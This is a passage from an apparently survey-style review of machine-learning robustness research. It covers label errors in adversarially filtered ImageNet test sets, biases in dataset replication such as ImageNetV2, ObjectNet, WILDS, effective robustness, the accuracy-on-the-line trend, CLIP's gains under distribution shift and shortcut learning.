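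Researchers often search for label errors among images that models classify differently from their labels. Guo ranked the images by the classifiers' average confidence in the label and kept the same number from the bottom of the list. Of these, 58% had wrong labels, close to the 61% from filtration. Wrong labels account for a larger share of the mistakes of better models, rising from 18% for AlexNet, the 2012 network, to 42% for the most accurate of the 66 classifiers. A test set built from the failures of a 2026 model may therefore need much more checking than one built from the failures of a ResNet-50.

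Some of the images are hard even though their labels are correct. Guo took the 5,735 images that at least 50 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that both relabellings confirm as showing only the labelled class. Another 36 models, not used in the filtering, averaged 44% accuracy on these images, compared with 79% on the full validation set.

### Why ImageNet-A has fewer wrong labels

ImageNet-A's labels were much more accurate than its strict filters would suggest. Guo gave 200 of its photographs to a volunteer, who saw each label and its definition but no model's answer. The volunteer could not decide whether the label was right for 60 photographs, and judged 14 of the labels wrong for the other 140 (10%, 95% interval 5% to 16%).

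That is no more than the 11.1% for ImageNet as a whole. A fairer comparison is with ImageNet's own images of the same 200 classes, where 6.5% of labels are wrong. That rate is also inside the interval, so there is no clear sign that label errors are more common in ImageNet-A, but a sample of 140 is too small to rule out a doubled error rate. The volunteer also missed 4 of 14 wrong labels on images with known answers, and correcting for that raises the estimate to 14%. Counting the labels on all the undecided photographs as correct gives 7%, and counting them all as wrong gives 37%.

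Two estimates that relied on models were lower. Two vision-language models acting as judges flagged 4.0% of a larger sample, but they caught only one of the 14 wrong labels the volunteer had found. Volkov and colleagues looked at the 3,541 ImageNet-A photographs on which GPT-5.4 and a version of SigLIP 2 gave the same answer. That answer differed from the label for 14.8% of them. On ordinary ImageNet images of the same classes, the two models are wrong together 2.6% of the time, and subtracting this leaves about 433 wrong labels, or 5.8% of the test set. They call this a lower bound, but that holds only if the models are no more likely to be wrong together on ImageNet-A, which is doubtful because its photographs were chosen for fooling models.

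For a filter that lets through as few images as ImageNet-A's does, Guo's curve predicts about 60% wrong labels, but the replay on ImageNet's own photographs gave 24%. One likely reason for the lower figure is the restricted class list. Confusions with the other 800 classes seem to be about as common for correctly labelled images as for wrongly labelled ones, so ruling them out lowers c and f together and makes the filter look stricter than it is.

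The rest of the difference, from 24% to about 10%, may be due to hand selection. Hendrycks and colleagues had far more candidates than they needed, so their students could drop anything doubtful. Results from visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture, also suggest that checking helps. In VQA v2, a large collection, 19% of the official answers had been given by fewer than half of ten annotators. Among the questions that six models all failed, the share was 66%. The comparable figure was only 10.5% in AdVQA, whose builders kept questions that fooled a model and then had people check that each one was valid.

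Still, nobody has relabelled ImageNet-A's candidate images before and after the students chose among them, so we can only guess how the hand selection affected label accuracy. The source of the photographs may also have helped accuracy, since many came from iNaturalist, where users check one another's identifications.

### Reading scores near 90%

If 10% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong, a model that named every photograph correctly would score about 90%. It would score 95% or 84% at the two ends of the interval. The best models already score about 93%, so either at most about 7% of the labels are wrong, or the models sometimes give the same wrong answer as the label.

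Classifiers do repeat wrong labels on ImageNet itself. Volkov and colleagues list 4,150 validation images that show some ImageNet object but not the one in the label. Their accuracy figures imply that EVA-02, a strong classifier trained on ImageNet, gives the wrong original label on at least a third of these images, and the zero-shot SigLIP 2 model on at least 14%. EVA-02 probably learned such mistakes from its training images, whose labels came from a similar process. A model trained on pictures and captions from the web might learn some of the mistakes in ImageNet-A's user tags in the same way, but this is speculation.

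The top scores of 2022 and 2026 differ by about half a point, or roughly 40 photographs. Between about 375 and 1,200 labels could be wrong, so label errors could easily explain that difference, though they could not explain the gap between DenseNet-121, at 2%, and today's best models.

### ImageNet-Hard: more wrong labels, similar rankings

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used a much stricter filter in *ImageNet-Hard*. They took images from ImageNet and other test sets based on it, including ImageNet-A, and cropped each one at nine positions and 36 levels of zoom. They kept an image only if OpenAI's CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, misclassified all 324 versions.

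Taesiri and colleagues knew that label errors would be a problem. One of them checked every surviving image and flagged 3,133 as ambiguous. Groups of students then voted on those, which removed 2,280. Further deletions left 10,980 images, and Taesiri and colleagues estimated that 14.7% of them still had label errors.

Guo's figure is about twice as high. Roughly half of the images come from ImageNet's validation set, so Guo could look up their ReImageNet labels. For 32% of these images, none of the answers that the test accepts was correct. For the other sources, a volunteer judged 41% of 143 images to have wrong labels. That figure is less reliable, partly because it includes photographs from ObjectNet, whose labels record what the photographer was asked to shoot, so some may be right even if a viewer can't recognise the object.

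Checking by hand therefore doesn't guarantee correct labels. ImageNet-A's builders chose which photographs to keep, while ImageNet-Hard's builders chose which to remove, and this difference may matter a lot when most candidates are doubtful. ImageNet-Hard also used all 1,000 classes, including many that look alike.

Correcting the labels changed the best model's score little. Guo rescored the ImageNet half, accepting only classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found in each picture. On images with at least one such class, the score went from 64.3% to 65.3%, with an interval of −0.2 to 2.2 points for the change. The model gained credit for 26% of its former errors, but this was nearly cancelled by the loss of credit for 13% of its former successes, where it had matched a label for something that wasn't in the picture. A more lenient method, which accepts both the new classes and the old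 label, raises the score by 8 points but still counts wrong answers as correct.

Rankings barely changed under the strict method. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places, and Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.93, so about 96% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. ImageNet-Hard is therefore more useful for choosing between models than you would expect from its 32% error rate, though it is much less useful for finding out what models can't recognise.

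### ImageNet objects in ImageNet-O

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected a random 400 pictures from ImageNet-O and found ImageNet objects in 20% of them. Some ImageNet-O categories overlap in meaning with ImageNet categories, such as "analytical balance" with "scale", or "pickle" with "cucumber". Other pictures happen to have an ImageNet object in the scene.

Such pictures penalise better models. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a flying fox, a large bat, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and the test counted this as a failure to detect an anomaly. A ResNet-50 classified the picture as a squirrel monkey, but the test gave it credit because its confidence was low.

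Adversarial filtration does not explain all of this. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked eleven other collections used for the same purpose, and the two with the highest rates, 59.5% and 57.0%, were not built by selecting images that fooled a model. ImageNet-O has about the lowest rate of the five sets they list as drawn from the larger ImageNet collection.

The contamination also cannot explain why models did so badly on ImageNet-O. A detector that ranked the 1,596 or so true anomalies above everything else, but could not tell the other 404 from ordinary images, would still have an area under the precision-recall curve of about 87%. The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored between 14% and 25%. Bitterwolf and colleagues also built a clean replacement, NINCO, by checking each of its 5,879 images. Their best detector still accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which look like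 ImageNet's sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, apparently mistaking them for bagels.

### Small objects and distracting backgrounds

Even when the label is right, a model may fail for a reason other than the one the test set's builders had in mind. Image classifiers usually receive a shrunken version of the photograph, cropped to the middle. If the object is small, only a few blurry pixels of it may remain.

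Taesiri and colleagues tested how much framing matters by counting a photograph as solved if any of several crops gave the right answer. With the 36 most useful crops, a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 0.2% to 55.7%, and CLIP's rose from 71.3% to 97.2%. These are upper limits, because picking the right crop requires knowing the label. Many attempts also make lucky guesses likely. With 200 classes, 36 different guesses would include the right answer 18% of the time, and 324 could cover every class. Guo found that when a ResNet-50 disagreed with an incorrect ImageNet label, at least one of 324 crops produced that label 78% of the time. A successful crop is therefore weak evidence that the model recognised the object.

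A simpler and more convincing test in the same study enlarged every ImageNet-A photograph and cropped it to the centre, without choosing a crop for each picture. This raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. The objects in ImageNet-A are often small and near the middle, so a new model could improve its score just by zooming in on the centre. The filter's ten crops would not have removed these photographs, since ten-crop testing moves the frame without zooming in much.

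*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) separated the effect of the background from the effect of object size. Ten volunteers drew a box around the object in each ImageNet-A photograph, and the team cropped to the box. A ResNet-50 then classified 25.2% of the images correctly, up from none. Cropping also enlarges the object, so the team ran a second test that kept it at about its original size. Accuracy in that test was 16.9%, which suggests that about two thirds of the gain came from removing the background and the rest from enlarging the object.

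The ResNet-50 still misclassified three quarters of the cropped photographs, and background and size can't explain those failures. Li and colleagues made a harder set from photographs that the network misclassified even after cropping, leaving out those with very small objects. Two trained annotators scored 79.5% and 76.7% on 600 of these, while the best classifier scored 49.6% on the whole set. Both annotators were right on only 384 of the 600, so many of these photographs are not easy for people and don't meet the usual definition of a natural adversarial example.

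The volunteers also removed 127 photographs, less than 2% of ImageNet-A, because they showed objects from several classes or were unrecognisable even with the label. One labelled "ambulance" had no ambulance in it. The share removed is far below the 10% in Guo's audit, perhaps because the volunteers' job was to draw boxes, not to check details such as an insect's species.

### Bias against the model used as the filter

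Filtering a test set by a model's failures also biases it against that model. CLIP, which was used to filter ImageNet-Hard, scores just 1.9% on it, while AlexNet, which is far weaker on ordinary photographs, scores 7.3% and a ResNet-50 scores 14.7%. A version of CLIP that takes larger images was not used in the filtering but scores only 2.0%, so the bias extends to closely related models.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this systematically with text in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 language models separately to filter four sets of questions, then tested all 18 models on each filtered set. The filtering method, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal features, removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats.

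Stronger filters made the questions harder for nearly every model. On one set, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. But almost every model dropped in the rankings when it was the filter, usually by several places, and none rose. Filtering also increased the share of questions on which human annotators had disagreed.

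Rankings changed depending on which model did the filtering, even among models that had not been used as filters. Some of this is probably chance, because when 18 models all score between 35% and 45%, a few questions can reorder them. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models, which might spread the disadvantage among them but would still select too many questions with disputed answers. They also advise against using the filter model's own score to measure how hard a test set is.

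Label errors can add to the bias. Guo compared the ImageNet-Hard scores of 22 image-text models, many of them versions of CLIP, with the scores predicted from their ImageNet accuracy. On average, the models scored 3.7 points below the prediction with the original labels and 2.1 points above it with corrected ones. However, some of the corrections came from AI judges. On the half with human corrections, the models' shortfall shrank from 12.5 to 8.4 points.

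### Existence and frequency

Defenders of filtered test sets can reply that these sets exist to show that failures happen, not to estimate how often. Hendrycks and colleagues present ImageNet-A largely in this way, as evidence that models share weaknesses. For that purpose it doesn't need to be a random sample, because thousands of clear photographs that a model can't classify are evidence of failure even if a biased search found them.

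The reply works well for ImageNet-A. DenseNet-121 got about 7,350 of the 7,500 photographs wrong. Even if 37% of the labels were wrong, the worst case from Guo's audit, at least 4,500 of those failures would be on correctly labelled photographs. The reply works less well for a set made only of images that every model fails. Most of those images have wrong labels, so someone would have to check each one before counting it as a failure.

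But researchers also use these sets to compare models and training methods, and the existence argument doesn't justify that use. Hendrycks and colleagues reported a gain of 0.13 points from one kind of training data, equivalent to about ten photographs. Large differences between models unrelated to the filter are probably real, but small ones may come from the labels, the framing of the objects or the choice of filter. Relabelling cannot turn a score on ImageNet-A into an error rate for everyday photographs. Measuring that rate requires photographs collected without first checking which ones a model gets wrong.

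## Newly collected test sets and comparisons across many models

Since 2019, several teams have collected new test sets without selecting for examples that models get wrong. Their estimates of the drop in accuracy range from a few percentage points to more than 40, partly because the teams photographed different things and partly because small decisions during collection greatly affect the results.

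### ImageNetV2: repeating the original procedure

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a second ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They downloaded photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals. Online workers then picked the pictures that showed a given class from grids of 48. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. A low value usually means the picture is confusing or has the wrong label.

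The grids also contained pictures from the old validation set, so the team could measure how often workers picked those. For each class, the team drew ten new pictures with roughly the same mix of selection frequencies as the old ones. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 pictures.

Every model did worse on it, usually by 11 to 14 points. ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicts the new accuracy well:

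new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

For ResNet-152 the line gives 66.7%, close to the real figure.

Chance moves a score on 10,000 photographs by about one point at most, too little to explain the drop. Each extra point on the old test set came with 1.11 points on the new one. This is evidence against a more plausible explanation, that overuse of the old set had inflated the scores, because the newest models should then have gained little on new photographs. Recht and colleagues concluded that the photographs themselves must differ, though they note that overuse could still have added about the same amount to every model's drop.

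They also built two other versions from the same pool of Flickr pictures, and removed the wrong labels they found in all three.

| How the team chose ten pictures per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old set (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any picture with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten that workers picked most often | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

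A choice that most users of a test set would never hear about changed the average score by 14 points. The first row is also odd, because workers picked the old validation pictures 71% of the time, slightly less often than the ImageNetV2 pictures, yet models were much less accurate on the new pictures.

### How much of the drop came from the matching

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces most of the drop to the matching step and illustrates the problem with coins. Suppose we have a pile of trick coins that always land heads and a pile of fair ones. We flip every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that land heads each time, about one in a thousand. Their records match those of the trick coins perfectly, but about half of their next flips will be tails.

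ImageNet's builders had already removed poor pictures, but the new pool of Flickr candidates still contained many. When about three quarters of the workers pick a Flickr candidate, it is more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same score to be a mediocre picture that scored well by chance. Matching the two on noisy scores therefore puts worse pictures into the new set.

In a simple version of the problem, Engstrom and colleagues describe the spread of true selection frequencies among Flickr candidates by two numbers, α and β. With n workers per picture, the new set then behaves like a blend:

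share resembling ImageNet = n / (n + α + β)

share resembling unfiltered Flickr = (α + β) / (n + α + β)

With ten workers and α = β = 2, about 71% of the blend resembles ImageNet and 29% resembles unfiltered Flickr. Using more workers reduces the Flickr share but doesn't eliminate it.

The team then showed each picture in both sets to 40 new workers. Workers selected the ImageNet pictures 85.2% of the time and the ImageNetV2 pictures 80.7% of the time, so the new set was harder for people to confirm after all. After reweighting ImageNetV2 to match ImageNet's true selection frequencies and allowing for noise in the new measurements, the team estimated that 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop remained. They also repeated the matching on the first study's raw data, using five workers per picture instead of ten. The drop grew from 12 points to 14, as their account predicts.

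Both teams agree that models do worse on pictures that fewer people pick. But if Engstrom and colleagues are right, about 8 of the 12 points come from pictures that are harder for people too, which is a much less alarming failure. The remaining 3.6 points might shrink further, for instance because two generations of workers approved the ImageNet pictures and only the second approved the new ones. The correction also lowers the slope of the line to 1.01, with an error of 0.09, so the newest models no longer show a clear extra advantage on new photographs. They don't show a disadvantage either, so the case against overuse as the explanation is weaker but still stands.

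### ObjectNet: unusual rooms, angles and rotations

People who put photographs online tend to show a chair upright, from the front, in a room where chairs belong. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tried to collect pictures without these habits. They paid 5,982 online workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. An app randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, and drew a box on the phone's screen to show how the object should lie. Checkers were told to be lenient, so that they wouldn't favour pictures that are easy for people, but they still rejected about half of the 95,824 pictures, often because a worker had photographed a screen. This left 50,000 pictures in 313 classes.

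ImageNet has 113 of these classes. On those, six well-known classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's own pictures. ResNet-152 classified 29% of the images correctly. In a small pilot, seven people reached about 95% when asked which objects were in the scene.

Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the factors they controlled. For each class, they ranked the rooms by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the rankings over all classes. The gap between the best and worst rooms was 15 points. The corresponding gaps were 20 points for rotation and 15 for camera angle.

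This calculation overstates how much rooms and angles matter, although they probably do have some effect. Ranking the rooms by accuracy creates a gap between the best and worst even when the room makes no difference. Each class has about 160 pictures, or 40 per room, and an accuracy measured on 40 pictures can easily vary by six or seven points by chance. Chance alone would therefore put the best of four such accuracies more than ten points above the worst on average.

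A retraining test gives better evidence that ObjectNet's pictures are hard for more than superficial reasons. Retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet pictures per class raised accuracy on the shared classes from 29% to 39%, and using 64 pictures per class raised it to only 50%. On eleven other image collections, retraining on eight pictures per class had typically added about 37 points.

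Borji (2020), in *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet*, objected that ObjectNet scenes are cluttered, and that a classifier built to name one object shouldn't have to find it first. He drew boxes around the objects in all 18,574 pictures of the shared classes and ran six classifiers on the boxes alone. In his own tests this raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points overall, and from 27% to 70% for bananas. But his scores on whole pictures were lower than the published ones, and the gain over the published scores was only 10 to 15 points. He calculates that even if the boxes added 30 points to the best published result, a gap of at least 15 points would remain. He also found some wrong labels, and objects that people could hardly recognise.

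ObjectNet measures how much models depend on the usual arrangement of things, using small, movable objects that workers could handle safely. It gives every rotation an equal chance, so chairs lie upside down in bathrooms far more often than in real life. Neither number is therefore an error rate for ordinary homes.

### WILDS: shifts from real applications

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) looked for distribution shifts in tasks that people already wanted models to do. For *WILDS*, they worked with specialists from each field to assemble ten datasets and divided each by source, such as the hospital a tissue slide came from or the camera that took a wildlife photograph. Some tests use sources absent from the training data, while others use subgroups that were in it and report the score for the subgroup on which the model does worst.

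| Task | What the shifted score covers | Measure | Comparison score | Shifted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting tumours in tissue slides (Camelyon17) | A new hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Naming animals in wildlife photographs (iWildCam) | New cameras | F1 averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding wheat heads in field photographs (GlobalWheat) | New places and seasons | Accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% |
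| Classifying land use from satellites (FMoW) | Later years, worst region | Accuracy | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Flagging toxic comments (CivilComments) | Worst demographic group | Accuracy | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Completing Python code (Py150) | New codebases | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4% | 67.9% |

(F1 is a score that falls both when a model misses an animal and when it names the wrong one.)

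Choosing a comparison score is hard because new test data may be more difficult for any model. A model trained on European wheat fields, for example, might do worse on North American ones only because they are more densely planted. To check this, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included some of the new fields and tested both models on the same photographs. The second model did much better, so the photographs weren't too hard in themselves. The researchers ran the same comparison for the satellite pictures. The two tumour scores, however, come from different slides, so part of the 23-point gap could reflect harder slides at the new hospital.

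Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods designed for distribution shift, but these rarely beat ordinary training. The clear exception was detecting toxic comments, where the best method raised accuracy on the worst group from 56% to 70%, still far below the average of 92%.

All ten WILDS datasets show a substantial drop in performance because the team required one. They left out several realistic shifts, including recognising objects from cars in different places and judging the tone of restaurant reviews written by new users, because the models' performance dropped little. WILDS is therefore good evidence that large drops occur in real applications, but it doesn't show how large a typical drop is.

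### Effective robustness

A high score on a shifted test doesn't show that a model is robust to the shift itself, because a model that is better at everything will also score higher on that test. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two invented models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while Model B scores 90% and 76%. Model B scores one point higher on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for Model A.

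To separate the two effects, they define effective robustness as accuracy under shift beyond what a model's standard accuracy would predict:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the standard accuracy of model f, acc₂ is its shifted accuracy, and β is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same acc₁ usually get. In practice β comes from a line fitted through many ordinary models.

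The invented pair has no line of its own, but the ImageNetV2 line above will do as an illustration:

- For A, β(80) = 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6, so ρ = 75 − 68.6 = +6.4 points.
- For B, β(90) = 1.11 × 90 − 20.2 = 79.7, so ρ = 76 − 79.7 = −3.7 points.

Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its standard accuracy predicts. A model with lower effective robustness can still be more accurate on shifted photographs, which makes it the better choice for a user who classifies only those. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy when someone applies a technique to a given model. Both measures are necessary because a technique can do well on one and badly on the other. On a test that takes the worst of several similar video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness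 of 6.7 points, but the training lowered their standard accuracy so much that their relative robustness was −8.5 points.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that most techniques meant to improve robustness gave little or no robustness on unmodified photographs. They also compared effective robustness on ImageNetV2 with robustness to synthetic changes, which a program makes to existing pictures. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, and −0.05 for computed attacks (1 would be a perfect correlation and 0 none). Both correlations use robustness averaged over many kinds of change. Robustness to a few individual corruptions, such as blur, correlated better with robustness to some natural shifts, but training models on blurred pictures didn't make them noticeably more robust to those shifts.

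Only larger and more varied training sets helped on several natural shifts, and their gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and models first trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. The Noisy Student model, which used 300 million extra images, dropped 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. Another network trained on the same 300 million images showed no gain.

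The number of training images doesn't seem to affect effective robustness. When the team trained models on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed at zero. Cutting the number of classes didn't change it either. Both experiments only shrank ImageNet, so they can't show what happens with much larger datasets.

Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, made a cleaner comparison for the Instagram pictures, using the same network trained with and without them. With them, standard accuracy rose only from 79.3% to 82.2%, while the error score on corrupted pictures (on a scale where AlexNet gets 100) fell from 66.6 to 51.7. The same kind of training made a large difference to synthetic corruptions and a small one to ImageNetV2, and a single figure for "robustness" would hide that difference.

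### Accuracy on the line

The straight-line trend in the ImageNetV2 results also appears under many other distribution shifts. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on the standard test set. The points fell close to a straight line for new versions of old test sets, satellite images from later years, wildlife camera photos and simulated images of household objects.

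R², the share of the variation that a line accounts for, was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for the satellite pictures. Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved the model along the line but not off it. On such a shift, a developer can improve shifted accuracy just by improving standard accuracy.

The lines are straightest after rescaling both accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal curve's cumulative distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Recht and colleagues had offered a simple account of why this might work:

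1. Give each picture a difficulty τ, and let the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².
2. Give each model a skill s, and let it get a picture right with probability Φ(s − τ).
3. Averaging over all pictures, the model's accuracy is Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).
4. Applying Φ⁻¹ leaves (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1), which is a straight-line function of skill.

Two test sets can differ in μ and σ, but each model's skill is the same on both, so the models' rescaled accuracies on the two sets lie on a line. Suppose σ is 1 in both sets and μ, the average difficulty, rises by 0.5. A model with 90% standard accuracy then falls to about 82%, and one with 70% falls to about 57%. The weaker model loses more, 13 points compared with 8, much like the pattern on ImageNetV2.

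This account assumes that a picture is equally difficult for every model of the same skill. If two models rely on different cues, a shift may lower the accuracy of only one. In a related theory from Miller and colleagues, the line holds when the direction of the shift is unrelated to how the models were built. The line can break if someone chooses the shift after studying the models, or if a model's earlier training data contained hints about the shift.

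ImageNet-A fits the first description, and its scores break the pattern. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate on ImageNet than ResNet-50, the network used to filter ImageNet-A's images, scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A.

### Where the line fails

Some natural shifts also don't follow the pattern, even though nobody chose the test images because models failed on them. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% standard accuracy on the tumour slides from WILDS ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. A developer who compared these models by standard accuracy would have had almost no way to tell which ones would fail at the new hospital.

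For wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet followed one line (R² of 0.88), while models trained only on wildlife photographs followed another, much looser one (R² of 0.54). Adding plain random noise to small pictures also gave a poor fit (R² of 0.44), but R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the pictures. The team's theory had predicted this improvement, though it doesn't explain the hospital results.

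*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, together with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to make accuracy on shifted data fall as standard accuracy rises. The paper proves for linear classifiers that the error on shifted data must be large under certain conditions on the label noise and the irrelevant features. Roughly, a model that fits wrong labels must use some feature to tell those examples apart, and it can use irrelevant ones. The resulting errors may not appear until those features change.

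A line that fits well overall can also hide subsets of this kind. For example, a shifted test set might have 1,000 pictures, 200 of them with misleading backgrounds.

| | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Right on the 800 ordinary pictures | 560 | 680 |
| Right on the 200 misleading pictures | 120 | 60 |
| Accuracy on all 1,000 | 68% | 74% |

The better model is more accurate overall, as the line predicts, but it gets only half as many of the misleading pictures right as the other model. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen and colleagues looked for such subsets in widely used shift benchmarks. They used an optimisation method to select pictures on which models with higher standard accuracy did worse. The subsets sometimes contained more than half of the shifted test set,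 and their pictures often had something recognisable in common.

A search like this can succeed partly by luck, so a subset is convincing only if the pattern also appears in models that weren't used in the search. Still, the arithmetic alone shows that a test set can produce a straight line overall yet contain a large group of inputs for which the "better" model is the wrong choice.

### What CLIP changed

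Before 2021, models rarely scored far above the trend that predicts accuracy on naturally shifted test sets from ImageNet accuracy. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, exceeded that trend by a wide margin. Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.2%. CLIP scored 72.3% on ObjectNet, and the ResNet scored 32.6%. The difference on ImageNetV2 was much smaller, 70.1% against 64.3%.

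CLIP had more training data than earlier models, and it also differed from them in the source of that data, its use of captions instead of labels, and its training objective. In 2022 Fang and colleagues separated these factors in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original Flickr text for part of ImageNet so they could train on the same pictures with either captions or labels. Using captions made little difference to effective robustness, but changing the source of the pictures made a large difference. This agrees with the earlier finding that training on a smaller part of ImageNet leaves effective robustness unchanged.

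The benefit of varied data could, however, come from training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. A web collection is likely to include sketches, toys and odd camera angles, so a picture that is out-of-distribution for an ImageNet model may be quite familiar to CLIP. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in 2023 by removing the web pictures that most resembled the test sets, until the closest remaining matches were no closer than those in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on the remaining pictures did worse on some of the tests, but its overall performance stayed high. Near-copies of the test pictures therefore can't be the main reason for CLIP's success.

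In a follow-up the next year, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, the same group instead removed whole styles from the training data. Models trained only on natural photographs did much worse on drawings and other renditions. Together, the two results suggest that CLIP benefits a lot from having seen a style in training but doesn't need to have seen very similar pictures.

Another explanation is that effective robustness compares a shifted score with a score on familiar data, and ImageNet isn't familiar data for CLIP. A model trained on ImageNet has an advantage on the standard test that it loses on the shifted one, while CLIP never had that advantage. Miller and colleagues had already seen this effect in models trained without captions. They tested ordinary ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and on a newer version of it, without training them on either.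 These models scored above the usual line, by even more than two CLIP models did.

In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi and colleagues proposed a correction that predicts the shifted score from accuracy on several standard tests, including one drawn from the web data. With this baseline, much of the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models disappears. This affects how the scores are explained, but whichever baseline is right, 72% is still far better than 33% for someone who wants to recognise household objects at odd angles.

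CLIP's advantage also depends on the test. In 2024 Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal, which compares photographs of the same kinds of animals on common and less common backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. CLIP models lost a lot of accuracy on the less common backgrounds, and ImageNet models lost less. The team chose backgrounds where a CLIP model did badly, so the comparison is biased against CLIP. The results still show that CLIP models relied on backgrounds despite training on web-scale data.

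### Where the question stands in 2026

The contents of the training data remain the best-supported explanation for the gains since 2021. How to measure those gains is less clear for models trained on most of the public web, because no standard test is clearly similar to their training data or clearly different from it. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* that both earlier training and the choice of reference data affect the relation between standard and shifted accuracy.

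Their own experiments suggest a use for synthetic corruptions that the earlier correlations did not show. They tested 44 classifiers, including image-text models, on ImageNet pictures that other researchers had rephotographed from screens and prints under 216 capture conditions. For each model, they took the pictures it classified correctly in their original form, applied 18 synthetic corruptions to each, and ranked the pictures by how much confidence the model kept in the right class.

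When pictures were ranked by the model's responses to corrupted copies, the riskiest fifth contained 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions. Ranking by the model's ordinary confidence gave 58% and 36%, and a random fifth would contain about 20%. A model's responses to corrupted copies can therefore help a tester decide which pictures to try first, even though robustness to corruptions is a poor guide to which model will cope best with new photographs.

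## Experiments on why models fail: shortcuts, hidden subgroups and underspecification

Newly collected photographs differ from the old ones in many ways, so researchers cannot tell which difference caused a drop in accuracy. To find the cause, they change one thing at a time, such as an object's texture, its background, or the random seed used in training.

### How a network learns a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many odd failures of neural networks happen because the network has learned a shortcut instead of the rule its developers wanted. They demonstrate this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network does very well on new pictures that follow the same pattern. When the shapes can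 appear anywhere, it does no better than guessing, because it learned the positions instead of the shapes.

At least three rules fit the training pictures. A network could classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules give the right answer on every picture from that source, so they get the same score on any test set from it, however large. Only a picture on which the rules give different answers, such as a star at the top left, can tell them apart, and the source never produces one.

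Cues in real data rarely match the label perfectly. If a cue agrees with the label in 98% of photographs, a model that uses only that cue will score 98%. The test set then contains exceptions, but they appear only as a 2% error rate, which looks like ordinary imperfection unless someone sorts the mistakes by cue.

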